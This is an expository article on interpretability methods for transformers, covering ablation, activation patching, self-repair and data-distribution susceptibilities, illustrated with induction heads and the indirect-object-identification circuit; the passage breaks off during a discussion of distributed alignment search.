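# Perturbing the data distribution, ablation and activation patching as ways to locate structure in neural networks

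## Where one can intervene in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs fit a body of data. People choose the data, the layout of the function and the adjustment procedure, but not what the individual numbers end up doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out after training, often by interfering with a network and observing what changes.

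To find out which part of a network does what, researchers can remove a part (ablation), replace its output with its output on a different input (activation patching), or estimate how it would respond if the training data had been slightly different (perturbing the data distribution). The measured effect of this perturbation is called a susceptibility. Ablation and patching are standard tools, but susceptibilities are recent, and most of the evidence about them comes from small language models with between 3 million and roughly 1.4 billion parameters.

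### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training, which then stay fixed for every text. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes when making predictions for a particular text, so they change with the text. Most confusion about intervening in networks comes from mixing up weights and activations.

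The usual picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still build on it. Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every part of every layer reads from it and adds something back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which the parts communicate. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

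h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + [what the attention heads of layer ℓ write] + [what the MLP layer writes].

The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the parts wrote. A last matrix converts that vector into a score (a logit) for each possible token, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can delete or replace one part's contribution. But the effects of the parts don't simply add up, because later parts read the stream too, so deleting an early contribution also changes what they write.

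Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Each head has weight matrices that turn the residual stream at every position into a query, a key and a value. The share of attention that position t gives to an earlier position s depends on how well the query at t matches the key at s:

A(t, s) = softmax over s of (query(t) · key(s) / √d),

where d is the length of these vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mix by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at t. So queries and keys settle where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix settle what the head moves. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it maps the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back.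 Barez and colleagues report that MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. They are also harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models and gave their poor success with them as one reason, which is partly why the cleanest results in this area concern networks that consist of attention heads alone.

From here on, a component is a chosen subset of the network's weights, such as the weights of one attention head or one MLP layer. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced susceptibilities, formally defines a component as a subset of the weights.

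Training needs a score to improve. For language models it is the next-token loss. Write q for the training distribution, that is, the probability with which a context x followed by a token y turns up in the training text, and p(y | x, w) for the probability that the network with weights w gives to y after x. The loss is

L(w) = − average over (x, y) drawn from q of log p(y | x, w).

The loss L is zero if the network always gives the true next token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it always gives it a probability of 1/100. Training adjusts the weights w to lower L. Because L is defined using the distribution q, changing q changes the loss and, in general, which weights achieve a low loss.

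### Completing "Prior" a second time

Suppose a text about patents contains the words "Prior Art", and "Prior" appears again some lines later. A reader would guess that "Art" comes next, and so will a decent language model. Baker and colleagues use this phrase to illustrate an induction pattern, which has the form [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Treating each word as one token, a pair of tokens occurs, the first token appears again, and the second is the natural continuation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the term to longer repeated sequences. Baker and colleagues count a pair only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in the data at large. Otherwise a network could predict the second token correctly from general statistics, without using the earlier passage.

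Elhage and colleagues explained how a network does this by starting with smaller models. A transformer with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the present one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also use an earlier token and copy crudely, by raising the odds of tokens that have already appeared and plausibly fit, but it cannot check what came after "Prior" last time. With two layers, it can do so by combining two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and at "Art" it writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Prior". In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Prior" forms a query that matches keys marked "preceded by Prior", including the key at "Art". The induction head attends there and copies "Art" forward, raising that token's logit. If the current token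 has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because the first "Art" and the second "Prior" share no information until an earlier head has moved it. The same paper stresses that induction heads are ordinary attention heads that acquired this role in training. Elhage and colleagues checked their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where normal word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) turns that test into the definition, counting any head that raises the probability of [B] on repeated random tokens as an induction head.

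Baker and colleagues study a network with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They rely on earlier ablation work on the same model, which identified five of the sixteen heads as part of its induction circuit. (A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour.) In layer:head notation, the five heads are the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, a current-token head 0:5, and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. This list makes the model a good test bed, since any new method for finding structure ought to separate these heads from the rest.

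### What would count as finding a function

The localisation question is: which components carry a given function, and by what evidence would anyone know?

Researchers intervene in a network to test whether it uses the information they find in it. A head that attends from the second "Prior" to "Art" plausibly contributes to the network's output, but its attention pattern does not show that later computation uses what it copies. Similarly, a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations, can show that the information is there but not that the network relies on it. Barez and colleagues set out two standards for interventions. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the set receives activations from a run on an altered text, so that only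 the set still carries the original information.

Even then one needs a control, because removing parts of a network tends to make it worse. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on a task that required learning a synthetic token sequence from the context. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads reduced accuracy little or not at all. This contrast ties the function to the induction heads, though the 3-billion-parameter model's remaining ability suggests that something else contributed too. Such partial results seem to be normal, so which components carry a behaviour is mostly a question of degree. According to Barez and colleagues,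 a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Two networks can score equally on the training data and compute their answers differently. If "Art" always follows "Prior" in the training text, one network might store the pair as a fixed association while another copies it by induction, and their losses could be identical. But in a text that begins with "Prior Work", the first might predict "Art" after a later "Prior", while the second predicts "Work". *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the general condition of deep learning, because the training data leave open many low-loss weight settings that can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. It adds that most current methods for giving models acceptable aims, such as fine-tuning on human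 preferences, work by shaping the data and so determine the inner workings only indirectly. It is a position paper and doesn't show that any deployed model has learned the wrong aim. But if networks can differ in this way over a two-word phrase, it is hard to see why they couldn't also differ in the goals they pursue, which is the reason to ask whether internal measurements could reveal a learned goal before behaviour does.

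### Input, activations, weights, data

There are four things an experimenter can change, and the literature's vocabulary makes them easy to mix up.

| What changes | What stays the same | With "Prior Art" |
|---|---|---|
| One input | The weights | Replace the early "Art" with "Work" and see whether the completion follows |
| Activations during a run | The weights and the text | Set the output of head 1:6 to zero while the network reads the text |
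| The weights | The text and the training distribution | Nudge the matrices of head 1:6 and measure the loss over a large sample of text |
| The data distribution that defines the loss | The finished network, until someone fits its weights again | Give legal text a slightly larger share of the training data and ask how head 1:6 would respond |

Changing the input shows what the behaviour depends on, but not where it is located in the network. Locating it requires changing the network's activations or weights, and the distinction between these is less sharp than the table suggests. Setting a head's output to zero on every text has exactly the same effect as setting its output matrix to zero, so this form of ablation is also a weight change. If one instead overwrites the head's output with what it computed on another text, the substituted values vary with both texts, and in general no single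 setting of the weights would reproduce them all. Weight changes can also be very small, while deletions can't. Baker and colleagues distinguish ablations, which perturb activations, from susceptibilities, which measure how various losses move together when one perturbs the weights.

The most misleading term is "corrupted". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some chosen activations with the saved ones, and looks at how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". When one of the two prompts is the normal case, researchers call it clean and the other corrupted. Corrupting a prompt changes a few words of the input to a trained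 model, while the training data and weights stay the same. Activation patching thus combines a change of input with a change of activations. In the running example, the corrupted text would have "Prior Work" where the clean one has "Prior Art", and the experiment would locate the components that respond to that difference. It would not test how training on different text would have changed the network.

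A data-distribution perturbation asks just that sort of question. Baker and colleagues mix the training distribution q with a second one, q′, such as legal text or computer code, which they call the probe distribution:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

With h = 0.01, one training example in a hundred comes from the probe distribution. Since the loss is an average over the data, it becomes (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w), where L′ is the loss on the probe distribution alone. This changes how weights are scored but doesn't alter the trained network, so the patent text still produces the same activations. A susceptibility measures, to first order, how this change in the loss would affect the average of some quantity tied to one component, taken over weight settings near the trained ones.

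Timaeus, the research organisation to which Baker and colleagues belong, places this in a longer chain. Patterns in the training data shape the loss as a function of the weights, the shape of the loss steers learning, and learning determines which algorithms the network ends up running. A data-distribution perturbation acts at the start of that chain, whereas ablation and patching act at the end, on algorithms already in place. Changing the data distribution is easy to confuse with changing the input, because both kinds of experiment can use the same documents. Running a trained model on many court opinions and recording its activations is a repeated change of input, while raising the share of court opinions in q changes what the weights are fitted to.

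## Removing a component by ablation

To ablate a component, an experimenter picks a value to put in place of its output, runs the network on some text with that value substituted, and subtracts the loss of the untouched ("clean") network from the loss of the altered one:

effect = L(ablated) − L(clean).

Head 1:6 is one of the two induction heads in the 3-million-parameter network of Baker and colleagues. In an example with invented numbers, the clean network gives "Art" a probability of 0.8 (a loss of 0.22) after the second "Prior" in the patent text. Setting the head's output to zero lowers that probability to 0.1 (a loss of 2.30), so the ablation raises the loss on that token by 2.08. But if only one token in fifty completes a repeated pair, and the head does almost nothing elsewhere, the ablation raises the average loss over the whole text by only about 0.04. The same head can therefore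 look vital or negligible depending on the text chosen.

One can measure the loss after an ablation against the true next token or against the clean network's own predictions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the clean network's predictions. Ablating a component can lower the loss on the true token, because some components make particular predictions worse. When the loss is measured against the clean network's predictions, any change in the output counts as damage, even if it makes the prediction more accurate.

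### The value that goes in its place

Removing a component means replacing its output with another vector, because later layers still read the residual stream. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text drawn at random. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant vector that harms performance on the task least. All four replacements are independent of the current text, so they delete all the information the component provided about it.

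The measured effects still differ widely. Suppose that a component's output on text x comes down to a single number a(x), which adds β·a(x) to the logit of the right token. Substituting v changes that logit by

β (v − a(x)).

Suppose β = 0.5 and the component outputs 11 on this text and 10 on average. Zero ablation then lowers the logit by 5.5, while mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. Most of the 5.5 drop comes from removing a constant that the component adds on every text. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

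A replacement can also add false information. If an experimenter replaces head 1:6's output on the patent text with its output on a recipe, the new output may raise the logit of "oil". Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried. Their argument for optimal ablation is that the average damage over random replacements can't be lower than the damage from the best single one. No replacement that ignores the input can therefore do less damage than the optimal constant. Since the other methods delete no more than optimal ablation does, any extra damage must come from spoofing.

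Li and Janson measured this on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP layer in several ways and compared the results with those of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with other names and so leaves most of the other information intact.

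| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. The choice of ablation method also changes the ranking of components, which matters more if the aim is to find the important ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a pruned model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation.

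Optimal ablation misses a component that writes the same useful vector on every prompt of a task, because the best constant replacement is that same vector and the measured effect is zero. Mean ablation misses it for the same reason, so zero ablation is more informative in this case.

### Deleting weights instead of outputs

Just as zeroing a head's output is equivalent to zeroing its output matrix, zeroing a neuron in an MLP layer is equivalent to zeroing its output weights. Mean and optimal ablation are also equivalent to changing the weights if the network has a bias term (a constant it adds regardless of input) that can supply the replacement vector. Resample ablation is not equivalent to a weight change, and neither is ablation at a single position in the text, because the weights are the same at every position.

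Deleting part of a head's weights differs from removing the whole head. If the query matrix is set to zero, every match score is zero, and softmax weights all available positions equally. The head can no longer attend to some positions more than others, but it still writes an average of the values.

Ablating a component's output also doesn't show which component's weights implement a behaviour. Head 1:6 relies on a previous-token head, so zeroing either one breaks the completion. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives a related warning that an effect from copying activations from a specialised model into its base model doesn't establish that the patched component's own parameters implement the capability.

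### What large and small effects show

A large effect shows that this network, on these inputs, depends on having the component's output rather than the chosen replacement. It doesn't show that the component computes the function, since the component may only pass on what an earlier one computed. Unless spoofing is ruled out, it also doesn't show that the component's information mattered. Some damage is nonspecific, so the experiment needs a control that ablates random heads.

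Small effects are harder to interpret. The component's output may already have been close to the replacement, or the component may not have been needed for the texts tested. It may improve predictions on some tokens and worsen them on others, so that the effects offset each other in the average. Another component may carry the same information, or later components may compensate for the ablation.

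An ablation also does not show what would happen under another intervention. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified single-block model. Whether removing a component flips the decision depends on the component's whole contribution, β·a(x), while the effect of copying in its value from another text depends on the difference between its values on the two texts. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other, so a component can flip the decision in one experiment but not in the other.

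### Self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). Some heads detect which name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The paper calls these backup name movers. It also describes negative name movers, which lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, possibly to hedge against confident mistakes.

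McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything downstream responds. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also break whatever relied on the layer.

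In one example from McGrath and colleagues, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers who found the backup heads had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues could rule that out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout.

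Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They resample-ablated the heads of several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data, and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablation. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

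Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Just before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length (this is the rescaling step, LayerNorm, set aside earlier). A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream and lowers the divisor to some S′. When a last-layer head goes and nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

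(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

If S/S′ = 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half the loss is recovered, even though no other component behaves differently. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, LayerNorm's divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all cases under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, a figure they offer as a rough indication and describe in one place as a share of the direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

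Much of the remaining compensation for the ablated head came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt, so one can't list them once and then freeze them.

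Ablation can still detect large effects despite self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a backup restores 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the others, so a partial loss of signal rarely changes which ones stand out, though it can misclassify borderline ones. They also remark, anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that holds up, the induction circuit is an unusually favourable case for ablation, and success there is weaker evidence that ablation works for other functions.

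### Activations that no text produces

The LayerNorm result made Rushing and Nanda doubt their initial view that models repair themselves on purpose. Ablation may put a network in an internal state that no input could produce, and training never shaped its behaviour in such states. They suggest that many cases of self-repair, though they don't claim this for all, could be uninteresting consequences of pushing the model off its usual distribution. They recommend either holding LayerNorm fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

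Replacing activations with naturally occurring values can still put a network in an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The researchers also measured departures from the natural distribution under three common interventions, though not under zero or mean ablation of components. Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant, because the output may then match what the experimenter expected.

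Some interventions change activations only slightly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3 and found that the altered activations were nearly parallel to the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Ordinary runs vary by a comparable amount. The paper didn't test ablation, which usually changes activations much more.

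Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) come closest to a reply to Rushing and Nanda in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to repair an ablation were already opposing the removed component in the clean run, and that removing it takes away what they oppose without switching anything on. To test this, they replaced deletion with a graded intervention. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers paired each statement with one that differed in a single attribute and had the opposite truth value. They then set the core neuron to a dose λ, where +1 is its value on the original statement, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint.

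A backup that switches on should stay flat as the dose falls and then jump. A component that always opposes the core should change in a straight line:

contribution(λ) = own + γλ, with γ < 0.

Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal.

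The dose scale also shows how little control zero ablation gives. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. For the true statement, zero lies at λ = −5, well past the false value. For the false statement, it lies at λ = +5, a fivefold exaggeration of the neuron's normal signal. Setting this neuron to zero therefore makes every statement look extremely false instead of removing the true/false signal.

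This is good evidence that some of what looks like repair is present before any ablation and doesn't need extreme activations. It fits Rushing and Nanda's view that nothing is repairing on purpose, but "artefact" is too dismissive a word for the coupling itself. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, at one answer position, and chose units whose weights point to words about truth. Grant and colleagues' argument also implies that a dose between two natural values can still clash with the rest of the network's state. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict the figure of 30%, because swapping a neuron's value needn't shorten the residual stream as deleting a head does.

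*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers independent support from runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 over some 100,000 tokens. The pattern is absent early in pretraining and appears later. When the researchers altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer in these models would therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which looks like compensation. This can't fully explain compensation, though, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern, and researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

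Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning on the IOI task, a model's self-repair of head 9.9 grew steadily until an abrupt shift. The backups might have become stronger. Larger logits might also explain the growth, because the LayerNorm formula implies that self-repair increases with logit size.

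### Removing several components together

If either of two heads is enough to complete "Prior Art", ablating one at a time finds nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. The remedy is to ablate both and look at the interaction:

effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B).

If ablating either of two components alone has an effect of 0 and ablating both has an effect of 2, the interaction is 2, and single ablations miss the function entirely. Finding such interactions is hard because there are so many combinations to test. A network with sixteen heads has 120 pairs of heads and more than 65,000 possible sets. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that even estimates for a single component contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the substituted activation.

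*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a known set of primary heads and then ranks the remaining heads as candidate backups. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, removing the right primary heads gave a score of 0.941, where 1 means that every documented backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. Removing random heads that did equal damage gave a score of 0.426. This is evidence that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not merely to general disruption of the network. The method depends on a good initial choice of heads, since adding four unrelated heads to the right set lowered the score to 0.74.

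Ablating a circuit doesn't always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the entire circuit it had identified for telling animate from inanimate things, then reran the same search on what was left. The search recovered almost nothing in all four models. The paper acknowledges that this search would miss a backup spread thinly over very many connections.

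## Replacing activations by activation patching

Ablating head 1:6 removes everything the head contributes to the patent text, whether or not it relates to copying "Art". Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two texts that differ in one respect, so the new activations differ from the old ones only in ways that follow from that difference. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

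### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares three runs of a network. The network reads the clean text in the first run and the corrupted text in the second. In the third, the patched run, it reads the corrupted text with one component's output taken from the clean run. If the network's output moves back toward the clean answer, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two texts.

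A common measure of the output is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one. Rescaling it gives a score:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the clean text contains "Prior Art", the corrupted text has "Prior Work" in the same place, and LD is the logit of "Art" minus the logit of "Work" for the token after the later "Prior".

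| Run | LD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head 1:6 patched | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted, with head 1:7 patched | −0.9 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted, with head 0:1 patched | −2.9 | 0.01 |

The last row doesn't show that the completion depends on 0:1, a previous-token head, because at the changed word 0:1 writes only that "Prior" came before, which is true in both texts. This pair of texts therefore reveals the heads that copy the second word but not the heads that help to find it. To reveal 0:1, one could change the early "Prior" instead, so that the corrupted text has "Modern Art". The induction heads then have nothing to match, and restoring what the previous-token heads write at "Art" should restore the match.

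### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to show which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to show which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a pair of small circuits to show that the two results can differ by more than their sign.

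In both circuits, component C reads from A and B, and only C feeds the output. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | No effect, because B is still off | Restores the output |
| Noise A alone | Breaks the output | No effect, because B is still on |
| Denoise C | Restores the output | Restores the output |
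| Noise C | Breaks the output | Breaks the output |

Noising one component at a time therefore finds the whole AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. AND gates occur where one component depends on another, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, and OR gates occur where a network has backup components.

A successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit, but may miss everything upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the combination. If the corrupted text consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's saved value already reflects clean versions of everything before it. The experiment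 therefore doesn't show that the head matters.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They added a gate that sums its inputs, and argued that noising fully recovers AND and sum gates, while denoising fully recovers OR and sum gates. They then ran both on GPT-2 small to sort its connections. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to sum gates. On the IOI task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

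Most circuit searches use noising alone. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting circuits varied more between random seeds than circuits found using both noising and denoising, presumably because the noising search keeps an arbitrary one of two redundant connections. Removing a circuit found using both methods also hurt task performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of connections. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found using both were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, because one path through an OR gate is enough for that. Which circuit is better depends on whether one wants to know how the model usually gets its answer or everything that would have to be removed to stop it from getting that answer.

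### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Some early work corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words. The alternative is to replace those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP layers five at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model recalls facts there, but the peak was hardly noticeable with word replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

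Noise may exaggerate the peak by disrupting the model in ways that no real text does. The evidence comes from the name mover heads in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, they give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the repeated name for the other one leaves this pattern intact, with the two names exchanging roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers brought the score back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so noise had disrupted something else too. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever suitable words exist.

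The choice of which words to corrupt also made a large difference. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first mention of both names revealed all three under almost every variant of the method.

The choice of metric can also hide components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which for a harmful head meant lowering the right name's probability by at least 0.027. That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a harmful head had to remove almost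 all of it to be detected. One of the two known negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and missed the threshold, though logit difference detected it.

Logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted model usually favours the corrupted answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most.

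### Finding the route, and doing it cheaply

A patch normally changes everything downstream of it. If patching A changes the output, A may act directly or through a later component B. Path patching separates these cases by letting the new value of A reach one chosen component while all others receive the old value. In the "Nobel Peace" network, an experimenter could restore only the route from "Nobel" to the head and the route from "Peace" to the neuron. If this restores "Prize", the head needs the clean "Nobel" but not the clean "Peace". Zhang and Nanda's search missed several known parts of the IOI circuit, and they concluded that finding all of it requires path patching and much manual inspection.

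Cost soon becomes a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one takes 144 runs for every pair of texts, and there are far more connections than heads. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a is a component's activation and m is the metric, then

effect of patching ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · (gradient of m with respect to a).

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations, which is not true for OR gates. Suppose C = min(1, A + B), with A and B both equal to 1 in the clean run. Reducing A slightly leaves C at 1, so the gradient and the estimated effect of noising A are both zero. The same is true for B. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates based on noising miss every connection in an OR gate.

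A greedy search instead tests connections one at a time and discards those that don't matter. In this example it would discard A, then find that B now matters and keep it, or the reverse if it started with B. A third family of methods gives each connection an adjustable mask and uses gradient descent to find a small set that preserves the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared methods on *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models, and found that attribution and mask methods were best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable contributions. The competition scored circuits by how faithfully they reproduced the model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes. Including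 backups does little to improve this score, so a method can leave them out and still do well.

Calculating what each component adds directly to the output takes even less compute, because it requires no intervention. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this as a substitute for patching on two reward models with 8 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. Since the score is a single number, one can calculate each component's direct contribution to it exactly. Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the ranking of components by direct contribution had an average correlation of −0.256 with the ranking by patching effect in one model and −0.027 in the other. This is a single-author preprint, but the result fits the earlier finding that a layer's direct effect poorly predicts the effect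 of removing it.

### Pathways that the patch itself opens

A network may represent a feature as a direction in the space of a component's activations, so that no single component or neuron corresponds to it. To test a direction v, an experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched = a(B) + (v · a(A) − v · a(B)) v,

where a(A) and a(B) are the activations on the two texts and v has length 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a v for which this patch changes the output as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed in a place the model doesn't normally use.

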